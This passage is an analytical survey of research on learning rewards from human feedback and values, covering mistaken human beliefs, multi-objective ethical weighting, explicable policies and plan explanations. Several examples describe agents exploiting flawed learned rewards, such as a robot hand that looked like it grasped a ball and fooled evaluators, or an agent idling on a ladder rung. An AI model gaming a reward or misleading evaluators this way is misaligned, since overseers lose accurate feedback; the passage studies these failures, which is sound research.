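The argument holds only if the ideal belief is accurate about how much actions are worth, which the definition doesn't guarantee. Someone who believed the best action was only slightly better than the second best would still give all the right labels, even if the real gap were 100. A slightly different belief could then reverse the choice and lose 100 in value each time. Dandekar and colleagues describe the ideal belief both as accurate and as whatever belief produces the best policy, but the theorem is sound only under the first description.

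A corollary extends the bound to several disagreements by replacing δ with the largest of them. The extended bound fails when a person misjudges two actions in the same state in opposite directions. Suppose γ is 0.2 and an agent chooses once between two roads, then collects a reward at the next step. Given how the agent drives, road A leads to a reward of 10 and road B to a reward of 1, so they are worth 2 and 0.2 when the agent chooses. The only clips show the choice of road, so no label can change how the agent drives afterwards. A person who underrates its driving on A and overrates it on B expects rewards of 5 and 6, worth 1 and 1.2. Both errors are 1, so the corollary limits the loss to 1/0.8, or 1.25. But the person prefers B, and an agent that follows this preference loses 1.8. The same can happen with γ close to 1 if the agent spends most of its time in the misjudged state.

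The paper's appendix does not exclude this case. In one version of the proof, the worst outcome is an agent stuck forever on the single most misjudged action, but a choice depends on the values of two actions. A later version weights each disagreement by how often the agent visits the state. This is more informative, because an error about a rarely visited state matters little, but it assumes that each disagreement changes the action in a different state. Doubling the bound to 2δ/(1 − γ) repairs the corollary, because two errors of at most δ can reverse a gap of at most 2δ. *An Analysis of Frame-skipping in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) has the same factor of two in its bound for an agent that acts on misjudged action values, and credits Singh and Yee with many similar results.

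The repair leaves the main message intact, but noise changes it in one respect. When people choose noisily and the trained policy reflects this by choosing at random in proportion to e^(αQ), there is no threshold below which an error is harmless. Dandekar and colleagues show that overrating an action by δ raises its probability from p to

p·e^(αδ) / (1 + p(e^(αδ) − 1)).

If α is 1 and the ideal policy would take a bad action 10% of the time, overrating that action by 2 raises the rate to 45%.

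### Accurate beliefs did not always win

Dandekar and colleagues tested the idea on a grid of 49 squares with simulated people. The agent starts in one corner and receives a reward of 200 for reaching the next corner along the same edge. Two cliff squares on that edge each carry a penalty of 200, and every other move carries a penalty of 1. The researchers represented a limited agent by making it take a random action with a fixed probability, called its noise level. The simulated person assumed some noise level, which could be wrong, and compared 100 random runs based on that assumption. The table gives the average return after training.

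| Noise the person assumed | Real noise 0 | Real noise 0.1 | Real noise 0.3 | Real noise 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **7.92** | **3.11** | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 0.1 | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 0.3 | 1.71 | −0.88 | **−3.70** | −8.18 |
| 0.5 | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | **−7.36** |

The accurate belief gave the best result at three of the four noise levels. Dandekar and colleagues explain that a person who assumes too little noise teaches the agent to walk close to the cliff, where a noisy agent often falls. At a noise level of 0.1, though, assuming a perfect agent gave more than twice the return of the accurate belief. The 95% confidence intervals are about ±0.15, too narrow for chance to explain the difference. At 0.3, the accurate belief was better by only 0.37, and its interval slightly overlaps the one for assuming a perfect agent.

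The results also do not get steadily worse as the belief moves away from the truth. For a noise-free agent, assuming a level of 0.5 was twice as good as assuming 0.3. This might be because the number a person has in mind affects both which pairs they find easy to tell apart and which roads they favour, but the experiment does not separate the two effects.

The result at 0.1 matters for the theory because it shows that the two descriptions of the ideal belief can pick out different beliefs. The false belief produced the better policy there. Telling people the truth about an agent therefore seems to be a good default when the agent is clumsy and its mistakes are serious, but not something that always improves training.

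### Priming people who judge a car

Simulated people hold whatever beliefs researchers give them, so Dandekar and colleagues tested whether real people's choices depend on what they think of an agent. They recruited 259 participants online to compare clips from a driving simulator. One group first watched the car obey the law, avoid obstacles and overtake a slower vehicle. Another watched it drift across lanes and crash. A control group saw neither video.

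Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. Both clips in a pair showed legal driving on the same route for the same length of time, but the driving in one was faster and left less room for error. For example, one pair shows the car waiting behind a slow vehicle in the first clip, and overtaking it and getting further along the road in the second.

After attention checks, 146 participants remained. The researchers removed eight at random to leave 46 in each group, and kept only answers that people reported extremely high confidence in. People who had seen the crash chose the cautious clips more often than people who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31, where 0 means no difference and 1 means that everyone who saw the crash was more cautious than everyone who saw the good driving. Neither group differed significantly from the control group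 (p = 0.229 for the crash and 0.847 for the good driving).

So beliefs about the car probably did affect the comparisons, but the researchers needed two deliberately extreme videos to show it. The crash may also have made people more cautious about driving in general. The researchers had GPT-4 rate participants' opinions of the car from their written comments, and the ratings were lower after the crash video. This fits the researchers' explanation but doesn't rule out general caution. A fourth group that watched a human driver crash would have helped to separate the two explanations. Nobody trained a car on the answers, so it is unknown whether the shift in preferences would have produced better driving.

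Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling people about an agent's known limitations and collecting comparisons in rounds, with fresh examples of what the current policy can do. This reverses the direction of alignment by changing people's beliefs to fit the agent. It also gives whoever chooses the examples some power over the answers. The researchers warn that an interface could steer people toward a preferred outcome by hiding an agent's failures, and advise showing a representative sample.

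One could instead accept people's caution. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that someone may prefer an action that fits their own beliefs to the optimal one, for instance because it is safer. Its agent maximises the environment's reward plus a learned human reward multiplied by a weight, λ_H. With a large weight, the agent respects a passenger's dislike of overtaking, but it also drives as if it were clumsy when the passenger has merely underestimated its skill, because the sum does not include the passenger's reason for preferring the slower clip.

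### Working back from a mistaken judgement

People can also be wrong about what an agent has already done. In an early experiment by Amodei and colleagues, evaluators watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but it looked like a grasp from the camera's angle, so the evaluators approved the wrong behaviour.

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose to credit the praise to what the evaluator believed had happened. They describe a run by its features, which are properties an evaluator cares about, such as whether the hand grasped the ball. If fᵢ is the strength with which feature i is really present and Rᵢ is how much the evaluator likes it, the run is worth

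G = f₁R₁ + f₂R₂ + …

The evaluator sees only an observation of the run, such as a video, and forms a belief bᵢ about each feature. The score they give is

F = b₁R₁ + b₂R₂ + …

The algorithm receives the scores, the beliefs and the real features, and has to work out what each run is worth. Suppose the two features are a grasped ball and an overturned cup. An evaluator watches a video of the hand hovering in front of the ball, believes it has grasped the ball without touching the cup, and gives a score of 5. In a second video, the evaluator believes the hand has grasped the ball and overturned the cup, and gives a score of 3. A grasp must then be worth 5 and an overturned cup −2. The algorithm can therefore give the first run its correct value of 0, because the hand did neither.

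From the second video alone, the algorithm could infer that the two values add up to 3, but not what each one is. They could be 5 and −2, or 1 and 2, so a clean grasp could be worth either 5 or 1. This ambiguity is harmless if the robot can't grasp the ball without upsetting the cup, because then only the sum matters. Lang and Forré prove more generally that the values of all possible runs are identifiable if every combination of features that can occur is a weighted sum of combinations the evaluator believed they saw. The evaluator's beliefs can be false every time, as long as they are varied enough and available to the algorithm.

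That last requirement is the difficult one. If the algorithm wrongly assumes that the evaluator noticed the gap between hand and ball, it will conclude that the evaluator likes hovering, repeating the original mistake. The opposite error is at least as worrying. If the evaluator did notice the gap and approved because the hand was meant to wait for a signal, an algorithm that assumes the evaluator was mistaken would replace a real preference with one the evaluator never had.

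Lang and Forré partly relax the requirement. A substitute belief model "covers" the true one if it can represent every set of values and scores that the true model allows. If it also leaves no ambiguity, it recovers the right values without matching the person's beliefs exactly. For example, if an evaluator doesn't distinguish a scene from its mirror image, the algorithm may not need a list of the evaluator's concepts, because it can consider all the reward functions that give mirror images the same reward. They suggest building covering models from the internal features of large neural networks, if a linear map can convert those features into the person's own.

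A richer model is more likely to cover the person's beliefs, but it usually needs more varied feedback to determine its extra unknowns. Lang and Forré's work is entirely theoretical, and they leave to future research the case a designer would face in practice, where the model only nearly covers the truth.

### When means look like ends

An evaluator can give misleading feedback even after seeing exactly what an agent did and correctly predicting the consequences. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* illustrates this with Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. Her choice is the same whether she likes the taste of vegetables or dislikes it and eats them for her health, but an assistant should cook vegetables more often in the first case and look for healthier ice cream in the second.

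A program can learn the wrong reward if it assumes a different preference model from the one people use. Suppose people judge a clip by the rewards in it plus the value of its final state, which is the reward they anticipate from there. A program that assumes they judge only by the sum of the rewards in the clip will count the anticipated reward as reward already received. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy prove that when every clip shows a single step, and the comparisons link all the states, the learned reward equals the value of each state plus a constant. With longer clips, the learned reward is a mixture of reward and value.

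The example has three states. The agent spends most of its time in a waiting state, with a reward of 0. Each time it tries to move on, it succeeds with a small probability ε and reaches the means, which has a reward of −1. From the means, it can stay put or move to the end, which has a large reward M. From the end, it can return to the waiting state.

Let M = 100 and ε = 0.01, so that the wait lasts 100 steps on average. A full cycle takes 102 steps and earns 99, or 0.97 per step. Suppose the learned reward is correct except that it gives the means a reward of M/20, or 5, instead of −1. Under the learned reward, staying there forever earns 5 per step, while completing the cycle earns (5 + 100)/102, or 1.03 per step. The agent therefore stays and actually earns −1 per step, the worst possible result. A reward equal to each state's value is even worse.

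| Behaviour | True reward per step | Means rewarded with 5 | Value treated as reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete the cycle | 0.97 | 1.03 | 1.92 |
| Stay at the means | −1 | 5 | 97.06 |
| Stay in the waiting state | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column is so lopsided because being one step from the end is nearly as valuable as being at the end (97.06 against 99.03, counting from the waiting state).

With M/20 at the means, the agent stays there only if the average wait is more than 19 steps. If the average wait is 15 steps and M is 20, then under the same kind of learned reward the agent earns 1.24 per step from the cycle and 1 from staying, so it does what people wanted. The paper's theorem about slight mixtures therefore applies when M is large and ε is small. The paper's two warning signs are a highly rewarding state that the agent can't visit often and a valuable but unrewarding state that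 it can.

Something similar happened in practice. In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues used a reward learned from people to train an agent on the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The agent has to use a ladder on its way to a key, but it climbed to the top rung and stayed there. The learned reward rose as the agent climbed, which suggests that people had approved of the climb because it led toward the key. The *Skiing* agent that stopped between the flags made a comparable mistake with a reward its designers had written by hand. A more serious hypothetical case in the paper is an AI therapist for obsessive compulsive disorder. Human therapists ask patients to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for progressively longer. A program that learned to value the one-minute exercise for its own sake could repeat it indefinitely, because a cured patient would stop coming to do it.

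Learning advantages instead of rewards avoids the trap in principle. In the three-state example, every action in the full cycle has an advantage of 0, while staying at the means has an advantage of −1.97 per step, so the agent gains nothing by lingering. This works only if people judge clips by regret and the program learns their judgements accurately. Knox and colleagues found that agents trained with approximate advantages as rewards did badly in a set of tasks that end after a limited time.

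Under the belief-based model, someone who approves of the climb expects the agent to go on to the key, which may be a fair expectation for the agent in the clip. But training on that approval produces an agent that stays on the ladder, so the expectation becomes false. Comparing clips from the new policy would reveal this if they are long enough to show that the agent never leaves the top rung.

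## Adding the user's values to the task reward

A user can be right about every fact and still object to what an agent does. Even if the nurse knew that the ward was open and could predict the hospital cart's every move, they would still object to its route past the open consulting room, because patients deserve privacy.

### One reward for each value

Multi-objective reinforcement learning replaces the single reward with a list of rewards, such as one for the task and one for privacy. Each policy then has an expected return for each reward. A single reward handles conflicts between values or stakeholders badly. For these cases, *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Foale and colleagues, 2024) recommends a separate reward component for each value.

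Some choices are easy with such a list. *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the standard definition of Pareto dominance, in which one policy dominates another if it does at least as well on every component and better on at least one. We can therefore rule out a cart that is both slower and less private than another. But if policy A earns 10 on the task and 0 on privacy, while policy B earns 7 and 1, neither dominates, and somebody has to decide how much the privacy is worth.

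Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, reviewed how researchers have built ethics into rewards. Many add an ethical reward to the task reward, as here. Others only penalise unethical behaviour, which makes ethics a constraint on the task, and some also require the agent to behave ethically while it is learning. Vishwanath and colleagues consider it settled that such techniques can produce much ethical behaviour, and urge researchers to work on how to represent ethics in these terms.

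### Finding a large enough weight

Standard learning algorithms need a single reward number, so a designer who keeps the rewards separate still has to combine them before training. *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for guaranteeing alignment with multiple values* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2023) does this with a method called ethical embedding. The method starts from a strict order of values, in which the task may not come first. An ethical policy does as well as possible on the top value, then as well as possible on the next value among the policies that tie, and so on. Ethical embedding finds weights for the rewards that guarantee that every policy with the highest weighted total is ethical.

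With one value and a weight w, policy A has a total of 10 and policy B has 7 + w. B is the ethical policy, and it wins only if w is greater than 3. At exactly 3 the two tie and the agent could learn either. In general, the weight has to protect the ethical policy π against every less ethical rival ρ, from every starting state:

w > [V_task(ρ) − V_task(π)] / [V_value(π) − V_value(ρ)].

Beating a policy that is only slightly unethical may require the largest weight. A policy that earns 9 on the task and 0.8 on privacy gains 2 points over the ethical policy by giving up 0.2 of the value, so it raises the required weight from 3 to 10. A finite environment has a largest ratio of task reward gained to value lost, so a sufficient weight always exists.

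The proof for three or more values needs a repair. It first finds weights for the lower values, as if the top value did not exist, and then adds a large weight for the top value. For example, if safety comes before comfort, and comfort before the task, the proof weights comfort against the task before adding safety.

| Policy | Safety | Comfort | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Q | 1 | 1 | 5 |
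| R | 1 | 2 | 0 |

R is the ethical policy. If we ignore safety, P is best on comfort, and a comfort weight of 0.6 is enough to put it first. A large safety weight then eliminates P but leaves Q ahead of R. Eliminating P before choosing the comfort weight fixes this, though the comfort weight then has to exceed 5. So the theorem is true. The algorithm is unaffected because it computes all the policies that are best under some set of positive weights, picks out the ethical one, and uses a linear program to find weights that put it ahead of the others.

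Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues tried this on a simulated car that has to reach its destination without hitting pedestrians or driving over bumps. A policy that maximizes only the task reward receives 10 for the task but large penalties for safety and comfort. The ethical policy receives 6 for the task and no penalties. The algorithm set the weights to 1 for the task, 0.75 for comfort and 0.55 for safety. With these weights, a simple learning algorithm found the ethical policy.

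Safety is the top value in this example, yet it has the smallest weight (assuming the paper lists the weights in the order in which it defines the rewards). This does no harm on this map, where the car can avoid both pedestrians and bumps. Each collision and each bump carries a penalty of 10 points before weighting. On a street where the car could avoid a pedestrian only by driving over a bump, the weighted penalty would be 7.5 for the bump and 5.5 for the pedestrian, so the car would hit the pedestrian. The linear program minimises the ethical policy's weighted total. That policy incurs no penalties, so its total is 6 whatever the weights on safety and comfort, and a safer set of weights would not improve the result.

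The weights therefore do not measure how much anyone cares about each value. A later version, *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems* (2026), confirms that the car's ethical behaviour changes with the order of the values, so the designer expresses moral judgement by choosing that order. The method also takes a lot of computation. On one family of test grids it took 6 seconds with four values, 49 seconds with five, 12 minutes with six and nearly five hours with seven, though each added value also made the grid seven times larger.

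### When the setting changes

A designer who chose a weight of 3.1 for the cart would get policy B. That weight can fail in a building where violating privacy saves much more time, just as the 3-point penalty for passing the consulting room failed when the private route became longer. The table compares the weight with a strict priority for privacy. Each pair gives the return on the task, then on privacy. In the second row, the weight would have to exceed 13 to protect privacy.

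| Situation | Option 1 | Option 2 | Weight of 3.1 selects | Strict priority selects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original building | 10, 0 | 7, 1 | Option 2 | Option 2 |
| Larger task gain | 20, 0 | 7, 1 | Option 1 | Option 2 |
| Tiny privacy gain | 7, 1 | 0, 1.001 | Option 1 | Option 2 |

A weight can fail even when the building stays the same. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) applies the embedding to a simulated dilemma in which an agent has its own task but should also rescue people and avoid pushing them. A weight of 0.53 was enough when every run began in the usual starting state, but guaranteeing ethical behaviour from every state required a weight of 3.56. An agent trained with the smaller weight could behave well in every ordinary run but badly if something moved it into a state it would not normally reach.

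Strict priority avoids this problem but has the fault shown in the last row, where the cart gives up the whole delivery for a negligible gain in privacy. If every trip carries some tiny risk of passing an open door, a cart that puts privacy strictly first will never leave its charging point. Ethical embedding has the same fault in the environment for which the designer computed the weights, because it is built to reproduce strict priority there. A designer could instead require a minimum level of privacy and maximise the task reward subject to that requirement. The cart could then make deliveries without letting privacy fall below the minimum, but somebody has to choose that minimum, and the cart gains nothing by exceeding it.

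### Learning what people value

So far the designer has supplied both the value rewards and their order. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues try to learn both from people. They split the problem into grounding values and learning value systems. Grounding a value means giving its name a measurable meaning in a particular setting, so that a program can compare how well two runs respect it. A person's value system describes how that person weighs the grounded values against one another.

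In their example, a driver chooses between two routes. The city route scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, and the motorway scores −2.1 and −1.2. A driver who gave efficiency strict priority would take the city route. If the driver instead gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability, the totals are −5.6 for the city and −5.4 for the motorway, so the driver takes the motorway. Efficiency still matters more to this driver, but the motorway's large advantage in sustainability outweighs its small disadvantage in efficiency.

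A program can also learn the weights from this choice. If sustainability has a weight of 1, taking the motorway implies that efficiency has a weight below 0.8/0.3, or 2.67. If the same driver later gives up 0.8 in sustainability to gain 0.5 in efficiency, the weight must be above 1.6. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues fit neural networks instead of solving inequalities, but they use the same kind of evidence. The weights mean little without the scales they apply to. If we measured efficiency on a scale with twice as many points, a driver with an efficiency weight of 2 would go through the city instead of taking the motorway.

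The grounding comes from asking people which of two runs is better on a single value. Demonstrations of ideal behaviour would be less informative, because many different rewards could explain them and they provide little information about how to rank imperfect runs. The weights come from observing what each person chooses overall. This approach assumes that people roughly agree on what each value means, that a run's score on a value is the sum of its scores at each step, and that people choose rationally by the weighted total.

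People with the same understanding of safety may still disagree about how much comfort to sacrifice for it. A companion paper, *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), therefore learns one shared grounding and several sets of weights, one for each group. The algorithm assigns each person to the group whose weights best predict that person's choices, then adjusts the weights and the grounding to fit everyone's answers better, and repeats. It also trains a policy for each group and, as the policies improve, has people compare runs from them.

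Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested this on 15 simulated people in a firefighting task, where professionalism can conflict with saving lives at all costs, and 28 in the car task described above. They compared it with a version that learned only from a fixed set of comparisons, and with an existing multi-objective method.

| Measure | Fixed comparisons | Existing method | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
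| Choices predicted, firefighters | 91.5% | 92.2% | 96.8% |
| Choices predicted, car | 77.1% | 89.0% | 90.8% |
| Agreement on the meaning of comfort, car | 62.8% | 64.9% | 74.8% |
| Largest loss from the groups' policies, firefighters | 46.7 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| Largest loss from the groups' policies, car | 18.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 |

The "largest loss" rows show the most that could be lost, under any weighting of the values, by using the learned policies instead of reference policies. The new method is clearly better in the firefighter task, but its advantage in the car task is small. It also sorted the 14 different value systems in the car task into only four to six groups, so a group could represent a few people badly even if the average is good.

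With fixed comparisons, the learned rewards predicted 91.5% of the firefighters' choices and still produced incompetent policies, so predicting choices between existing runs is weak evidence that a reward is safe to train on. The new method predicted nine in ten choices in the car task, but its comfort judgments differed from the simulated people's in a quarter of comparisons (see the comfort row). It can therefore predict what people will choose without having learned what each of their values means, though some of the disagreement may come from runs that are equally comfortable. Even a perfect version would reproduce a user's priorities, including harmful ones.

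### Asking people to reflect

The researchers built the simulated people to share one meaning for each value, but real people may define the same value differently. *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2024) asked 21 people to judge whether an agent was respectful in a small game where four agents each own an orchard. Between them, the participants used 12 criteria. Some cared whether the agent stayed in its own orchard, others whether it took its neighbours' apples, and some excused bad behaviour if another agent had started it. Only one pair of participants used the same set of criteria.

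One criterion people used for respect was whether the agent picked up rubbish before eating apples. This depends on the order of events, so a sum of separate scores for each step can't capture it unless the state records what the agent has already done. Assuming that values are such sums makes value systems easy to learn, but it excludes some of what people meant by respect.

Blair and colleagues designed a dialogue to help people without technical training define such a value. The system sorts over a thousand runs into clusters and shows the user one from each. The user explains in a few sentences whether the agent was respectful. A language model, GPT-4 Turbo, suggests criteria the user may be applying and others to consider, and the user can accept, reject or revise them. The system then requests feedback on the run with the most uncertain classification. Finally, the language model uses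 the whole conversation to classify new runs, and these classifications can serve as a reward.

In a second study, nine people decided what a self-driving car should do when every option would harm someone. In both studies, each participant also labelled 50 cases, and the researchers used some of these to test the predictions. The orchard figures are adjusted so that guessing scores 50%.

| Source of the predictions | Orchard | Driving dilemmas |
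|---|---|---|
| Full dialogue | 68% | 65% |
| The user's initial explanations only | 59% | 53% |
| Neural network trained on 30 of the user's labels | 59% | 79% |
| Neural network trained on everyone's labels | 48% | 77% |

In the orchard, the dialogue did best with only four example runs, and pooling 630 labels from all participants was no better than guessing. This suggests that the participants' ideas of respect really did differ, and that averaging them produced a standard that was nobody's. On the driving dilemmas, where people agreed more, both networks beat the dialogue. (They worked from a list of each dilemma's features. With images as input, the personal network fell to 67%.)

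The researchers credit structured reflection for the improvement over the initial explanations. But the full dialogue also gave the language model more information, including an extra labelled example, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of reflection. Participants also said their idea of respect changed during the session, often because of the system's suggestions. They labelled the test cases afterwards, so the initial explanations may have scored poorly partly because they described views participants no longer held. It is hard to tell from the interviews whether the suggestions helped people discover what they valued or nudged them towards the language model's idea of respect.

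Blair and colleagues did not train any agents on these rewards. They cite earlier work in which agents were about as accurate as their reward models, but the incompetent firefighters show that this does not always hold. A reward that is wrong in about a third of cases would also give an agent plenty of mistakes to exploit.

### Moral or merely conforming?

Even if all of this works and the cart reliably takes the private corridor, some philosophers would still hesitate to call its behaviour moral. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (Knoks and Slavkovik, 2026) draws on the branch of philosophy that studies what "right", "good" and "reason" mean in any field, not only in ethics. It distinguishes a right action from a fitting response. Someone who donates to Doctors Without Borders because people are dying responds fittingly, while someone who donates because it looks good, or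 because most doctors have brown eyes, does the same thing without responding to what makes it right.

Knoks and Slavkovik propose that we can call a reinforcement learning policy moral only by reference to a separate reward that represents morality. They therefore criticise a well-known experiment in which Noothigattu and colleagues taught Pac-Man not to eat ghosts. The reward the program inferred from demonstrations mixed game points with penalties for eating ghosts, so Knoks and Slavkovik see no principled basis for calling the result moral, even when Pac-Man spares every ghost. They also discuss Abel and colleagues' agent, which does not know whether the ethical act is to bake people a cake or to kill them, and learns to ask first. It asks because asking has the highest expected reward, which makes any morality in its policy incidental.

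Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues do better on this test because they give each value its own reward. Knoks and Slavkovik object that the method ranks values in a fixed order, so one value always outweighs another. Saving a drowning child outweighs a promise to meet a friend for dinner, but in other situations a promise might outweigh someone's welfare. They also object that the task only has to rank below one value. It can rank above others, so the agent may sometimes put its task before morality.

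Ethical embedding could have gone further in separating the rewards. The designer keeps them separate in the calculations but adds them together before training starts, so the agent learns from one blended number, as in Pac-Man. The test also would not detect the problem in the method's own donation example, because the cart that merely follows the cleaner would pass as long as the cleaner stayed away from the consulting room during training.

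One could reply that reliable conduct is all we should ask of a machine. Knoks and Slavkovik themselves adopt a definition from Floridi and Sanders on which a moral agent is anything whose actions can cause moral good or evil, whatever its motives. Researchers who study norms in groups of software agents often call behaviour moral because it complies with norms that someone has declared moral. The patients in the consulting room are equally well protected whatever the machine's reasons. Wrong reasons did make game-playing agents fail when a coincidence ended, but on this view the remedy is to test conduct in more situations, and reasons matter only because they help predict what the agent will do next.

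That reply seems right about most of what a user needs, but it leaves out justification. A patient who waits two extra minutes for medicine can fairly ask why. The patient can weigh and dispute the answer "People were being examined in the room on the shorter route". Knoks and Slavkovik point out that "It maximised the reward" justifies nothing. A designer could supply the better answer, but it would correctly explain the cart's choice only if the people in the room had affected that choice.

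The rescue experiment is a harder case. The agent trained on weighted rewards learned that it could delay setting off and still reach the person in time. If it always arrives in time, someone who cares only about conduct will have no objection, but someone who thinks a life in danger is a reason to drop everything else will still find the delay wrong. Increasing the weight will not satisfy them as long as waiting does not reduce the agent's reward.

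## What an agent should do when its user is mistaken

The nurse's objection to the ward rests on a false belief, unlike the objection to the open consulting room. The cart can avoid the ward to suit that belief and deliver the medicine a minute late, or it can ignore the belief and surprise the nurse. The choice matters more when the false belief is about something dangerous.

### A car in the sleet

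In *Explicable Policy Search* (2022), Gong and Zhang studied a simulated self-driving car following another car on a highway in sleet. When the car in front suddenly slows down, the best move is to steer into the next lane, because brakes work poorly on the slippery road. But the people judging the car expected it to brake as it would on a dry road.

The car could brake, as its passengers expect, and risk a collision. It could pursue their underlying aim, a safe trip, by steering at once, but this would alarm passengers who trust the brakes. It could correct their false belief about the brakes, but only before the emergency, because there would be no time once it began. It could ask them in advance whether to brake or steer, but their answer would be based on the same false belief. It could also refuse to drive in sleet, which is safe, but the passengers would not get where they want to go,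 and a car that refused whenever it disagreed with them would be of little use.

Gong and Zhang tested the first two responses and a mixture of them.

### Trading return for expected behaviour

Researchers in this field call behaviour explicable if it matches what an observer expects. Explicable policy search looks for the policy that maximises

E[ Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ] − λ · D(p_A ‖ p_H).

The first term is the expected return. For each possible run, p_A is its probability under the agent's policy in the real environment, and p_H is the probability the user would give it. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log p_A − log p_H over the agent's runs. It is zero when every run is as likely as the user thinks, and it grows when the agent often does things the user considers unlikely. The weight λ sets how much return the agent gives up for a better match to the user's expectations.

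Suppose the car can only brake, for a return of 9.6, or steer, for a return of 11.9, and the user expects it to brake with probability 0.9. The best policy then brakes with odds of 9·e^(−2.3/λ) to 1, which is 8% of the time if λ is 0.5, 47% if λ is 1 and 74% if λ is 2. As λ grows, the probability of braking approaches 90% rather than 100%, because the policy also reproduces the user's uncertainty. If the user considers an action impossible, p_H is zero and the penalty for taking that action is infinite, so by this formula the hospital cart could never enter the ward, however much time that saved.

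The agent does not know p_H, so Gong and Zhang show people pairs of clips and ask which is more expected, where ordinary reward modelling asks which is better. From the answers they fit a score for each step,

u_H = log π_H(a | s) + log T_H(s′ | s, a),

which adds what the user thinks the agent will do to what the user thinks will happen next. The agent needs only the sum, so nobody has to separate the user's beliefs about the driver from those about the road. The reward for each step becomes r + λ(u_H + H_T + H_π), where H_T and H_π measure the randomness of the environment and of the policy.

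H_T seems to reward the agent for going where outcomes are random. With an exact u_H this does no harm, because randomness that the user also expects lowers u_H by the same amount. But Gong and Zhang clip and rescale their estimate of u_H. This keeps the penalty for "impossible" actions finite, but the two terms may no longer cancel. In principle, a car could then earn reward for choosing a slippery road.

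### Where the agent gave way

The first tests of the method used four small maps and simulated users. On two maps, the user overestimated how likely the agent was to stumble near a pit, and the agent took a detour around it. The other two maps had an icy path and a sandy one, and the user believed that the agent would slip on ice but cope with sand. On one of these, the agent would actually get stuck in sand, so it took the ice. On the other, it could cross sand slowly, so it took the sand as the user expected. The agent followed the user's false belief only where doing so lost little reward.

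Each cell in the table gives the average return, then the score that Gong and Zhang report for fit with the user's expectations.

| Map | Trained on return only | Trained on expectations only | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pit beside the route | 97.5 / 92.6 | 74.5 / 73.0 | 95.5 / 94.9 |
| Pit between two routes | 95.7 / 91.0 | 23.3 / 20.9 | 94.1 / 92.1 |
| Ice or impassable sand | 94.5 / 91.9 | −50.8 / −50.8 | 96.8 / 94.7 |
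| Ice or slow sand | 93.3 / 90.8 | 26.5 / 26.5 | 92.4 / 92.2 |

The score Gong and Zhang define is never above zero, so the second number must be something else. It is probably the return minus the penalty for surprising the user, because it is always close to the return and never higher. If so, the agent trained only on expectations matches the user's expectations best on the last two maps, but it is useless at the task. The combined agent matches them somewhat better than the return-only agent, with little or no loss of return. It handles sand well partly because Gong and Zhang tuned λ by hand for each map. When the simulated user had no false beliefs, the combined agent behaved like the return-only one.

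For the driving test, 14 people gave the training feedback. Although they knew it was sleeting, 12 of them expected the brakes to work well. But Gong and Zhang had just shown them the car braking on an ordinary road, so the study may have helped create this belief. Another 11 people then rated three cars from 1 to 10.

| Training | What the car does | Return | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return only | Steers at once | 11.9 | 5.0 |
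| Expectations only | Brakes in its lane and gets dangerously close | 9.6 | 5.9 |
| Combined, λ = 2 | Brakes, then steers | 11.0 | 7.6 |

The combined car kept most of the return and got the highest rating. The ratings differ significantly overall (p = 0.037), but with so few raters, its 1.7-point lead over the braking car could be chance. The braking car's lead over the car that steered at once could also be chance, though it hardly suggests that people rate safer cars higher.

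A weight also can't guarantee safety, since a car with a large enough λ would mostly brake. In *Safe Explicable Policy Search*, Hanni, Montaño and Zhang (2025) instead look for the policy that best fits the user's expectations within fixed limits on safety and performance. In their test, the 2022 method broke the safety limits.

### The smallest useful correction

An agent can also keep its plan and change the user's beliefs. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017), the agent searches for the smallest set of true facts that would make its plan the best in the user's model too.

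One example is the Fetch, a robot that may topple over unless it tucks in its arm and lowers its torso before moving. Tucking in the arm also lowers the torso. To carry a block somewhere, the robot picks it up, tucks, moves and puts it down. The user thinks the robot can move in any posture and that tucking affects only the arm.

| What the user learns | Best plan in the user's model | How the robot's plan looks |
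|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Pick up, move, put down | Tucking is pointless |
| Moving needs a tucked arm | Pick up, tuck, move, put down | Right |
| Moving needs a tucked arm and a lowered torso | Pick up, tuck, crouch, move, put down | A step is missing |
| Moving needs a lowered torso, and tucking lowers it | Pick up, tuck or crouch, move, put down | Right |

The second row gives the smallest explanation, a single fact, but the third row shows that one more true fact can invalidate it. The last row gives the smallest explanation that remains valid whatever else the user learns about the robot. It still omits the need for a tucked arm, so a user who then drove the robot by hand might lower its torso, leave its arm out and tip it over. An explanation chosen to justify one plan may not tell the user enough to make the next one.

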